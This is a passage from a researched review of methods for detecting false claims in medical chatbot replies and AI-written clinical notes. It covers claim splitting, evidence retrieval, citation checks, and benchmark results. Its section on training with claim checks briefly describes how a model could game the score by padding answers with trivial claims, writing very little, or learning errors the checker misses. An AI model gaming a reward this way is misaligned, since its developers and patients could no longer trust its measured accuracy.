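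The score also treats an uncertain claim like a false one. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that 7 were counted as errors only because the relevant Wikipedia page did not mention them, though it should have if they were true. *Baichuan-M3* counts a refuted claim as 1 and an uncertain one as 0.5. The toothache reply's hallucination rate by that measure is 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%.

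Neither number reflects what a reply leaves out. A reply that told the woman only to see a dentist soon would score 100%. In MedProbeBench, the cited sources backed 97% of the claims that had a link in the chapters by Baichuan-M3-Plus, the highest share of any system. But those chapters covered only 28% of the claims in the expert-written versions, less than the chapters by almost every other system.

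For a patient, a warning attached to each contradicted claim would probably be more useful than a percentage. She needs to know that the statement about ibuprofen is false, and she cannot tell from a score of 50% which half of the reply to ignore.

### Guidelines, papers, web pages and drug databases

Which claims a detector can check depends on the source it uses. Guidelines are best for checking advice because they recommend what to do and for whom, but they are slow to change and cover only some questions. Research papers are better for claims about what a treatment does, but a single paper can support a claim that later studies have overturned. *MedCite* (2025) searches PubMed for papers to cite in medical answers.

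The open web covers far more. Chen and colleagues took the top three Google results for each claim and used a model to extract the relevant sentences, but this method can include carelessly written pages as evidence. The checker in *Baichuan-M3* instead searches guidelines and other authoritative sources, repeating the search until it rates the evidence as sufficient.

Drug databases work differently because they store facts as separate entries instead of prose. A lookup for S2 would go like this:

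1. Find the drug names in the claim.
2. Convert brand names and misspellings to active ingredients, so that "Advil" becomes ibuprofen.
3. Look up the pair, ibuprofen and warfarin, in the table of interactions.
4. Compare the entry, a warning about bleeding, with the claim that the two are safe together.

The software checks a dose the same way, except that it compares numbers. It has to convert units and account for how often the patient takes the drug, and the limit may depend on age, weight or kidney function. A list of drug classes would also show that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

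Name lookup also helps detect false premises. The made-up painkiller Dentrovane would match no entry, so the chatbot could ask the woman to check the name on the package. It should not tell her outright that the drug does not exist, because the database may lack new products or those sold only abroad.

The main advantage of a database lookup is that it reliably distinguishes 400 mg from 4,000 mg, which a search by meaning may treat as nearly the same. But a missing entry for two drugs does not prove that they are safe together, and no drug database can determine whether someone should see a dentist about a tooth. Some systems store this kind of medical knowledge as a graph. MedFact, MedProbeBench and *Baichuan-M3* all check claims against text, so their results do not show how well a database lookup would work on a chatbot's replies.

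### How many errors the whole pipeline catches

Vladika and colleagues tested all the steps together and had the system rewrite any claim it judged false. Medical reviewers then checked the verdicts and compared the original answers with the rewritten ones. Sensitivity and specificity in the table are for single claims.

| Questions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
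|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to set up the system | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system missed about half of the false claims on questions the researchers had not used to set it up. The paper's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, which appears to be the 78% from the first row. The other sensitivities are uncertain, since the system flagged a claim in only 7 of the 60 answers in the second row.

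The specificity of 99% for each claim is much more encouraging. The answers had a median of seven claims, so about 7% of fully correct answers would get a false flag. Semantic entropy and DAS each wrongly flagged about 20% of good answers.

That figure may not apply to patient-facing chats. GPT-4o wrote the answers from the same guidelines that the system used to check them, so nearly every true claim had support in those guidelines. A chatbot that answers from memory will make true claims that a small library does not cover. The results also depended on the prompt. With no worked examples, the system caught 44% of false claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right.

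### When the reply names its own source

S3 raises a separate question because the reply itself offers evidence. Checking a citation can involve testing whether the source exists, whether any quotation from it is verbatim, and whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that the source should suit the user's situation. For example, a real study of healthy adults may not help someone taking warfarin.

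The easiest check is whether a source exists, because software can look up its title, authors, journal and year in a publication database. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical topics. One chatbot gave none. Of the 500 references from the other five, 169 had a hallucinated title and 308 were not relevant to the prompt. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing did worst, while Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for searching research papers, made almost no such errors. The chatbots are old, but the results show that a real title is not enough, since at least 139 of the irrelevant references did not have a hallucinated title.

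*Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a condition of the penis, sorts citations into four groups:

| | The information is there | The information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The source is as cited | Good citation | Real source, invented content |
| The source is not as cited | Link leads to a different page that has the information | Invented source and content |

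A detector that tests only whether the source exists would accept the top right group, where the reply cites a real guideline for something the guideline does not contain. It would also reject the bottom left group, where the patient could confirm the information.

Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated audit, in 2025. It opens the web sources that a model cited in its answer to a medical question and has a language model judge whether they support the statements in the answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that models with retrieval also had this problem, even when their links worked.

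### Testing quotations

If a reply only links to a long guideline, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 14 models to attach a verbatim quotation from a guideline to every claim. They had a model write 222 questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, all 14 models received the same guideline sections.

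Each sentence that made a medical claim then went through three checks. The first was whether it had a citation. The second, done by simple text matching, was whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting or an ellipsis. The third, done by a language model, was whether the quotation alone supported every part of the claim. The table shows the share of all claims that passed, for seven of the models.

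| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after a new search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

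Most models can now copy text accurately, but they still have trouble quoting enough of it to support a claim. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week. In most failures, the claim similarly contained a detail that the quotation lacked. Quotations that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

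The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections the model had received. The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 therefore measures how often a reader could confirm a claim from the quotation alone, and does not mean the rest of its claims were false or invented. Longer sentences failed more often, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Prompting models to quote support for every point helped most of them somewhat.

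The language model's verdicts are fairly reliable. Two people labeled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts, and the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85). But both people were study authors, and the test favored the model because the guidelines contained the answers to all the questions.

A quotation is more useful to a patient than a link alone, because she can read it immediately. But she may not notice that a sentence quoted from a guideline leaves out the detail she is about to act on. A quotation can also be accurate but out of date. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fully supported claim is not necessarily correct, complete or safe.

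### Checking claims during training

Claim checks can also help train a model to make fewer false claims. *Baichuan-M3* uses them in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rubric gives each response a score for quality. A second system splits the response into claims, searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

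Simply subtracting the share of bad claims would invite two tricks. A model can pad its answers with true but trivial claims, or write very little. The developers therefore count claims that mean the same thing once and give more weight to those closest to the main content. The total score is

R = quality + λ × (−weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims)

where λ depends on quality. It is close to 0 when the quality score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The model first learns to give good answers and then pays an increasing price for false claims in them.

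One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually, so a two-level cache stores earlier verdicts for reuse. The first level matches a new claim to an old one with exactly the same wording, and the second matches it to an old one with nearly the same meaning. As the cache filled up, the share of claims it covered rose from under 40% to about 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

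On HealthBench conversations, 2.45% of the final model's claims were refuted, compared with 4.68% for a version trained without the claim checks and 2.37% for GPT-5.2. At 2.45%, a reply that makes 40 claims would still contain about one refuted claim on average. The share of uncertain claims was also lower in the final model than in the version trained without the checks, at 2.07% compared with 3.64%, but the overall HealthBench score dropped slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

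These results probably understate the model's hallucinations somewhat. The developers measured them with a more careful version of the system they had used in training, with GPT-5 as the extractor and a live search for every claim. If that system misses certain kinds of errors, the model may have learned to make them, and the test would miss them too. Review by physicians who had no part in the training would be a better check.

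The report acknowledges that the cache's second level can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, so it could reuse a verdict on a safe dose for a dangerous one. The developers rely on the grouping and weighting of claims to limit the effect of such errors. But that step also compares claims by similarity of meaning, so it probably would not separate two doses that the cache had confused. In training, such a mistake only adds noise to the score, but in a live chat it could approve an overdose, so a detector there should compare doses as numbers before it reuses a verdict.

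## Where does checking against medical sources go wrong?

Vladika and colleagues built a system to check replies against guidelines, but it missed about half of the false claims on new questions. An error can get through when the software splits the reply into claims, when it searches for evidence, or when a model compares a claim with that evidence. For some claims, no source has a settled answer. A reply can also mislead a patient even if every claim in it passes the check.

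### Conditions lost in splitting

A model that splits a reply into claims for checking may drop a condition the reply included. For example, it may shorten "Ibuprofen is safe for short-term pain in adults who are not pregnant" to "Ibuprofen is safe for short-term pain." If the search then finds a warning about pregnancy, the detector flags a correct sentence. If the search finds a general recommendation, the detector approves a broader claim than the reply made, and a pregnant woman who sees only that claim could act on it.

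Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide a false connection between two true ones. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the toothache, who takes warfarin and is allergic to penicillin, to avoid ibuprofen because of her allergy. She should avoid ibuprofen, and she does have the allergy, so both claims pass. But the real reason to avoid it is that ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding while she takes warfarin. If she doesn't know that, she might take aspirin, which also raises the risk.

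Researchers who check how answers are split into claims find few outright mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims that a model had extracted from answers on non-medical subjects. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers about animal health, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, five of them slight shifts in meaning. Most of the problems were minor, but a slight shift in advice about medicines can drop a condition such as "not pregnant".

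Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, propose checking small groups of related clauses, which they call snippets, instead of single claims. Physicians had already marked 5,755 claims from 276 medical answers as true or false, and annotators grouped these claims by hand into 2,524 snippets. Judging from memory, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score for finding false statements of 0.32 on single claims and 0.43 on snippets. Among the snippets that joined several claims, the gain was largest for chains of cause or condition. About a quarter of the gain on joined claims came from clearer wording, and the rest came from the grouping.

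The remedy, checking claims in groups, depends on a strong model. When software grouped the claims by the method closest to the annotators', GPT-5.4 kept its gain, but four of the other five models did worse than on single claims. Grouping made no difference on a collection of one-sentence claims, which lose little when split. It can also let one false claim go unnoticed among true ones, so the annotators kept some claims separate.

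### Passages that are missing or beside the point

A search often returns text that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge the passages that a widely used medical search tool returned for 200 questions, with 16 passages per question. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled medical exam cases.

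| | Patients' questions | Exam-style cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage at all | 25% | 37% |
| Essential points that the passages covered | 40% | 26% |

The researchers gave these passages to models that were writing answers, not checking them, but a detector has to search the same kind of library. GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, and the share of its answers with no factual error fell by 6 percentage points, from 68% without search.

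Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, measured how retrieved evidence affects the checking of health claims. Their test set has 1,752 claims from five collections, each with a correct verdict of supported, contradicted or unaddressed. A model turned each claim into a PubMed search, and software passed the best-matching abstracts to the verifiers. The table gives the verifiers' macro-F1 with no evidence, with the retrieved abstracts, and with the reference evidence that came with each claim.

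| Verifier | No evidence | Retrieved abstracts | Reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biomedical classifiers | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Language models | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The language models did about as well as guessing without the right evidence, and their score nearly doubled with it. So they can use good evidence, but the search seldom found it. The abstracts made the classifiers less accurate, changing a correct verdict to a wrong one for about 28% of claims and a wrong verdict to a correct one for about 15%.

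Deka and Singh also calculate how much of the benefit of the reference evidence the search recovers:

utility recovery = (p with retrieved text − p with no evidence) / (p with reference evidence − p with no evidence)

Here p is the probability that the verifier gives to the correct verdict, and the average includes only claims for which the reference evidence helps. If p is 0.5 with no evidence, 0.9 with the reference and 0.4 with the retrieved abstracts, the result is (0.4 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or −0.25. The averages for the three classifiers were between −0.11 and −0.20, so on average the abstracts lowered the probability they gave to the correct verdict.

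Whether retrieval helps depends heavily on where a claim comes from. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, retrieval raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.12 to 0.50. On PUBHEALTH, which draws on health news and fact-checking websites, it lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.22. Checking such claims may require a guideline or public notice that PubMed does not contain. A patient's question about something in the news is probably more like the claims in PUBHEALTH.

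In the toothache case, a search on ibuprofen and warfarin might return a trial in which ibuprofen was safe after dental surgery. If the trial excluded people on warfarin, it would be irrelevant to the claim, but a verifier could easily count it as support.

Some evidence supports several remedies. Kim, Sohn and colleagues trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer as a new search query. Each change alone helped only sometimes, but together they raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MedMCQA exam questions from 53% to 65%. GPT-4o gained 3 percentage points on MedMCQA and nothing on three easier question sets. The researchers did not test the combination for checking replies, and a query based on a false answer might retrieve text that agrees with it.

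Deka and Singh simulated a system that searches PubMed only for claims from the two collections where searching had helped. The language models' macro-F1 rose to 0.38, compared with 0.34 when they always had the abstracts. But the researchers chose those collections using results on the same claims, and patients' questions aren't labeled by collection.

Shorter evidence also helps. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven of Google's Gemini models would manage patient cases written from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. All seven followed the guidance more often with a condensed excerpt than with the full text, which covers many kinds of patients at once.

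### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

A verifier can have the right passage and still misjudge how much it proves. Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether models could back their claims with quotations from guidelines, told their judge model to look for three kinds of overstatement:

- Strength: the guideline has "may consider" and the claim has "should".
- Scope: the guideline covers a subgroup and the claim covers everyone.
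- Cause: the source reports that two things occur together and the claim makes one the cause of the other.

Farrow and colleagues give an example of a claim that is broader than its source, in which a treatment that can help people with severe, treatment-resistant depression becomes "an effective treatment for depression." Most of the claim's words match the source, so a verifier that looks for similar text will tend to accept it.

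The number of supporting papers can also mislead, because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models treat another report of the same trial as new confirmation. In one case, the model starts with the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine-prevention drug erenumab. The researchers then give it either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug.

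When asked which of the two came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten runs. In five separate runs, the evidence also included the later STRIVE analysis, and GPT-5.5 was asked for an overall judgment. It marked the analysis as independent confirmation in all five. The same happened with an asthma drug and a group of kidney drugs. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake with exact copies of a report, so the problem lies with papers that look different but report on the same patients.

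The remedy was to label each report with its trial and tell the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, this cut GPT-5.5's errors from four runs in five to none, and the model still gave credit to trials that were independent. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the error in every run.

Krishna and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and only five of their 14 isolate this question. The repeated runs show that a model behaves consistently on one case, but they don't measure how common the error is. The error also doesn't always change the verdict, since erenumab may well work even if one trial is counted twice. It is more dangerous for a weak claim that depends on a single small trial, because a detector might approve the statement "several studies have confirmed this."

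### How errors compound

A claim gets the right treatment only if every step works. As an illustration, suppose that a model extracts 95% of claims correctly, that the search finds the right evidence for 90%, and that the verifier judges 86% correctly. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that come through all three steps is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of the claims therefore hit an error at some step, although no single step fails more than 14% of the time. The median reply in Vladika and colleagues' test had seven claims, and the chance that all seven go through every step without an error is 0.74⁷, or about 12%.

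Errors at different steps are probably not independent, because a long claim with two conditions is harder to split, search for and judge. The share of claims handled correctly at every step could be as high as 86% if the same claims failed at every step, but would be 71% if no claim failed at more than one step.

The extraction figure in this example is realistic, but the search figure may be too high. In the test by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, the search covered only 40% of the essential points for patients' questions. If it covered the same share of claims here, about a third of claims would come through. A detector that searches separately for each claim should do better. A failure also need not produce a wrong verdict, because the detector may report that it found no evidence. Even so, a better verifier can do little for claims whose evidence never reaches it.

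### When the sources disagree or run out

Guidelines can differ even when they draw on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares advice on osteoporosis. US guidelines use a tool with about ten variables to estimate fracture risk, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use one with about fifty more. A patient near the threshold for treatment could get different advice under the two sets of guidelines.

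Medical sources sometimes contradict each other directly. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a registry of known disagreements about ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome. For example, NICE, which writes guidelines for England, advises against graded exercise therapy, while IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, takes an opposing position. When someone asks "can I exercise with ME/CFS", the system presents both positions, which seems better than a verdict that depends on which document the search finds first. But the test covered only one disease, and a registry can include only conflicts that somebody has noticed.

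Guidelines also change. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared editions of *BMJ Best Practice* from December 2025 and September 2026 and found clinically substantive changes in 140 of 354 US topics. They wrote patient cases based on these changes and on the differences between the US and international editions. The table shows the average share of the models' plans that followed the relevant guidance, calculated from the researchers' reported averages and gains.

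| What the model had | US cases | International cases | Recently changed US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | 69% | 58% | 71% |
| Web search results | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| The matching guideline | 82% | 77% | 86% |

All seven models did worse with an outdated guideline, or one for the wrong region, than with no guideline. A detector that checks against outdated sources would probably fail in the same way, flagging correct new advice and approving the advice it replaced. Web search closed only a small part of the gap, partly because it returned older and American pages.

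On international cases, the models sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying American criteria. A patient in Britain would have little reason to suspect the advice was not local. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so the percentages are rough. In a check on 200 other cases, the grader agreed with physicians 89% of the time.

Some medical questions have little evidence to check against. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), clinical experts checked claims from Reddit health forums against summaries of randomized trials. In the last round, five experts each judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 verdicts they reported that the search had found no relevant trial. For example, a person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit interacts with two seizure medicines. No trial has tested this,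 and one may not be feasible. A drug-interaction reference might still help, so the result partly reflects the decision to search only for trials.

Experts can also disagree about the same evidence, and when they do, a detector has no single expert verdict to match. Another post suggested pineapple juice for sinus trouble. If the writer expected relief within days, the claim is false, but Joseph and colleagues explain that one expert might call this a minor inaccuracy and another a harmful falsehood. The experts' agreement on the overall verdicts was close to chance (kappa 0.12), although five claims are too few for a firm estimate.

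General sources can also give the wrong answer for a particular patient. In *MedSNIP*, annotators judged each snippet both as a general statement and for the specific patient or question, and the two verdicts differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). The published percentages imply that about 100 of these were false in general but right for the patient, and a little over 20 were true in general but wrong for the patient. A detector that checks only against medical sources would tend to raise false alarms on the larger group. The smaller group is more dangerous because it includes advice like recommending amoxicillin to someone allergic to penicillin.

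### Replies that mislead with supported claims

Suppose the toothache reply had contained only three statements: ibuprofen relieves dental pain well, pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and most adults can take it for a few days. A detector would find support for each one in medical sources. But the reply would still be dangerous for a woman on warfarin, because it doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

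Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of misleading health posts on social media, lists selective use of research and misleading use of denominators and time windows among the common patterns. If a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it doubles the risk, but 9,998 in 10,000 people still avoid the side effect. Both statements are true, but a patient who reads only the first may refuse a drug they would have accepted after reading only the second. A reply can also mislead by leaving the signs of an emergency until its last line, after several paragraphs of less urgent advice.

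Confirming a supported claim can also reinforce a mistaken belief behind the question. In one of the Reddit posts, a person said their ADHD medicine seemed to stop working late in each menstrual cycle, and that they had heard herbs can regulate the cycle. The experts thought the person was mistaken to link the medicine's effect to the cycle. If a detector confirmed the claim about herbs, it would seem to confirm that link too, without addressing the problem with the medicine.

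In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, were much more accurate than complete. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench and had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Some of the gap may be due to the test, because the rubrics describe a full reply to a patient and the overviews averaged 283 words.

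An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it. The software that judged support agreed with people on only 81 of 100 statements, and noise in its judgments can hide a weak relationship. But the finding is plausible, because a cited page can support a false statement.

Farrow and colleagues found that checking replies against retrieved sources caught some errors that rubrics had missed, which suggests using both methods. However, the source checks also flagged some of the original replies, to which the researchers had added no errors.

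### What is different when a patient asks

Patients describe symptoms in everyday words and often have no diagnosis to search for. When Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five guidelines by title, it picked the right one for 97% of treatment cases but only 56% of cases that required working out the diagnosis. Lay wording is not always the main obstacle, though, because in the test by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, searches with patients' questions returned more relevant passages than searches with the exam cases, which were full of clinical detail.

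Google's AI Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites than its ordinary results did, and the pages they cited scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. After correcting for the software's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements attributed to them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews without sources were most common for the riskiest questions, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky.

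A detector that searches the open web can find the same false statement on many pages, often because one page copied another. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrased repetition influenced models more than distinct supporting documents did. Restricting the search to guidelines and official sites avoids much of this repetition, but it leaves more claims without evidence to check them against.

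That problem is worse in languages with few guidelines. The detector can translate the claim and search in English, but it may then check the claim against American or British advice when the patient's health service offers different drugs. There is little evidence on this, since Agnoli and colleagues searched only in US English and Iqbal and colleagues used only English text.

### Withholding a verdict or asking a question

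When the evidence is weak, a detector can decline to judge. Iqbal and colleagues built a verifier that searches the web and PubMed for up to five rounds and gives each verdict a confidence score. When it judged nearly every snippet in the test set, its F1 score for false statements was 0.50, almost the same as the 0.49 it had without searching. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90 raised the F1 score to 0.55 but left 39% of the snippets without a verdict. That would leave a lot of advice unchecked in a patient-facing chat, and even the confident verdicts were often wrong.

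Joseph and colleagues argue that the software should talk with the patient before giving a verdict. It would ask the person with ADHD what "regulating" the cycle is supposed to achieve, point out the mistaken assumption, and suggest a related question that research can answer. If it found no useful evidence, it would tell the patient. It could also ask where the patient lives, which could help it choose the right guideline. The proposal fits the kinds of failure the experts encountered, but Joseph and colleagues did not build or test such a system, and they acknowledge that it could be slow and hard to run at scale.

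## How is a reply checked against what the patient said and the patient's record?

A detector has to compare the reply with the conversation, instead of with medical sources, to catch S1, the false statement that the woman with the toothache has no allergies. A short conversation fits in a judge model's prompt, so the detector can skip the search step, which often fails when looking for medical evidence.

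The check has four steps:

1. List what the patient has said and when, and add dated entries from the medical record if the chatbot has access to one.
2. Split the reply into claims and keep those about the patient.
3. Decide whether the list entails each claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Flag the contradictions and mark the claims that have no support.

| Claim in a reply to the woman | What the conversation contains | Verdict |
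|---|---|---|
| She has no allergies | She is allergic to penicillin | Contradicted |
| She takes a blood thinner | She takes warfarin | Supported |
| Her kidneys are healthy | Nothing | Not addressed |
| Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | Nothing, since this is not a fact about her | Left to a check against medical sources |

The second verdict relies on the fact that warfarin is a blood thinner, so even this check needs some medical vocabulary. Without the second step, the detector would also flag sound advice such as S4.

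Most of the evidence comes from AI-written notes and summaries for clinicians. These are easier to check than a chatbot's reply, because nearly everything in them should come from the consultation or the record.

### What doctors find in AI-written notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, most of which tested different ways of prompting GPT-4 to write notes. Each experiment used 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. For each note, two doctors from a group of 50 checked whether the transcript supported every sentence and whether the note left out any relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

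They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and sorted them into four types:

| Type | What the note does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds information that the transcript lacks | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause without explicit support | 20 |

The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This holds for individual errors, but the notes contained more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). More than half of the major omissions concerned the problem that had brought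 the patient in.

The researchers then graded the risk of major errors the way medical device makers do, by combining how likely an error was with how much harm it could do. Their five-level harm scale runs from minor to catastrophic and accounts for how many patients an error affects. A single death counts as "major" harm, and only several deaths, or permanent or severe injury to several people, count as "catastrophic".

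The 1.47% is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations were spread evenly at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. But the hallucinations were spread unevenly across experiments, so the average doesn't describe any single system. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another comparison, a more detailed prompt that also told the model to write "unknown" for missing information reduced major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

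In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. They confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of 565 notes, counting omissions as well as false statements. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

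### Can software find these errors?

BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, tested this on conversations between clinicians and patients. Natural hallucinations are rare and hard to collect, so the researchers also made artificial ones by leaving the summary unchanged and having a model remove one or more facts from the transcript. If the summary mentions knee pain and the edited transcript no longer does, the summary contains a hallucination. Medical scribes checked and corrected the 570 edited transcripts.

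A second dataset contains errors that four models made while summarizing. Clinical experts labeled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error. The first three counted as errors.

BN and colleagues measured the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors in a summary. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

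| Detector | Facts removed from the transcript | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, a general detector that tests claims for entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, another general detector | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt asking a language model to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from the summary, checked by a language model against the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
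| Facts from both texts, matched by similarity of meaning (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE did best on the artificial errors but almost failed on the natural ones. No general detector scored above 0.16 on natural errors. Good results on news articles or artificial errors are therefore a poor reason to trust a detector in a clinic.

The researchers were surprised that listing the facts from both texts worked better than checking against the full transcript. They suggest this is because a list gives the model less text to search. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a newer one may do better with a whole transcript.

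BN and colleagues write that their methods generalize well to natural errors. The methods held up better than the others, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. A correlation also doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell from it how many bad summaries a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### Checking against a whole medical record

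A hospital record can contain hundreds of pages, so a detector may have to search it. *VeriFact*, by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), splits both the text and the patient's record into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the record, with their dates and the kind of note they come from. A language model then chooses one of three verdicts:

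- Supported: the record fully backs the statement.
- Not supported: the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- Not addressed: the record does not mention it.

In one example, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact classified 27 of the summary's 30 statements as supported by his record. It rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since according to the nurses' notes the tube was for a procedure. It classified a statement about his vomiting as not addressed in the record.

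Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from a public set of hospital records. Three clinicians labeled each of 13,290 statements from summaries written by a model and by the patients' own doctors, and the researchers usually treated the majority label as correct. The table shows agreement on the model's summaries.

| | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 88.5% | 84.7% |
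| VeriFact with the final verdicts | 88.8% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician, but the two rows measure different things. When two clinicians disagree, only one of them has to be wrong. If there were only two possible verdicts and each clinician independently got 94% of them right, two clinicians would agree about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), close to the observed figure for single claims. By the same reasoning, clinicians would be right about 92% of the time on whole sentences. VeriFact would then be worse than a typical clinician on claims and about equal on sentences.

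If VeriFact judged the 77-year-old man's summary correctly, a checker that approved every statement would also have scored 90% on it. Unsupported statements are harder to judge, even for clinicians. When at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%, about what it would be if the clinicians had split two to one every time.

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070 statements and results from newer judge models. According to Fox and colleagues, the best version of VeriFact reached 93.2%.

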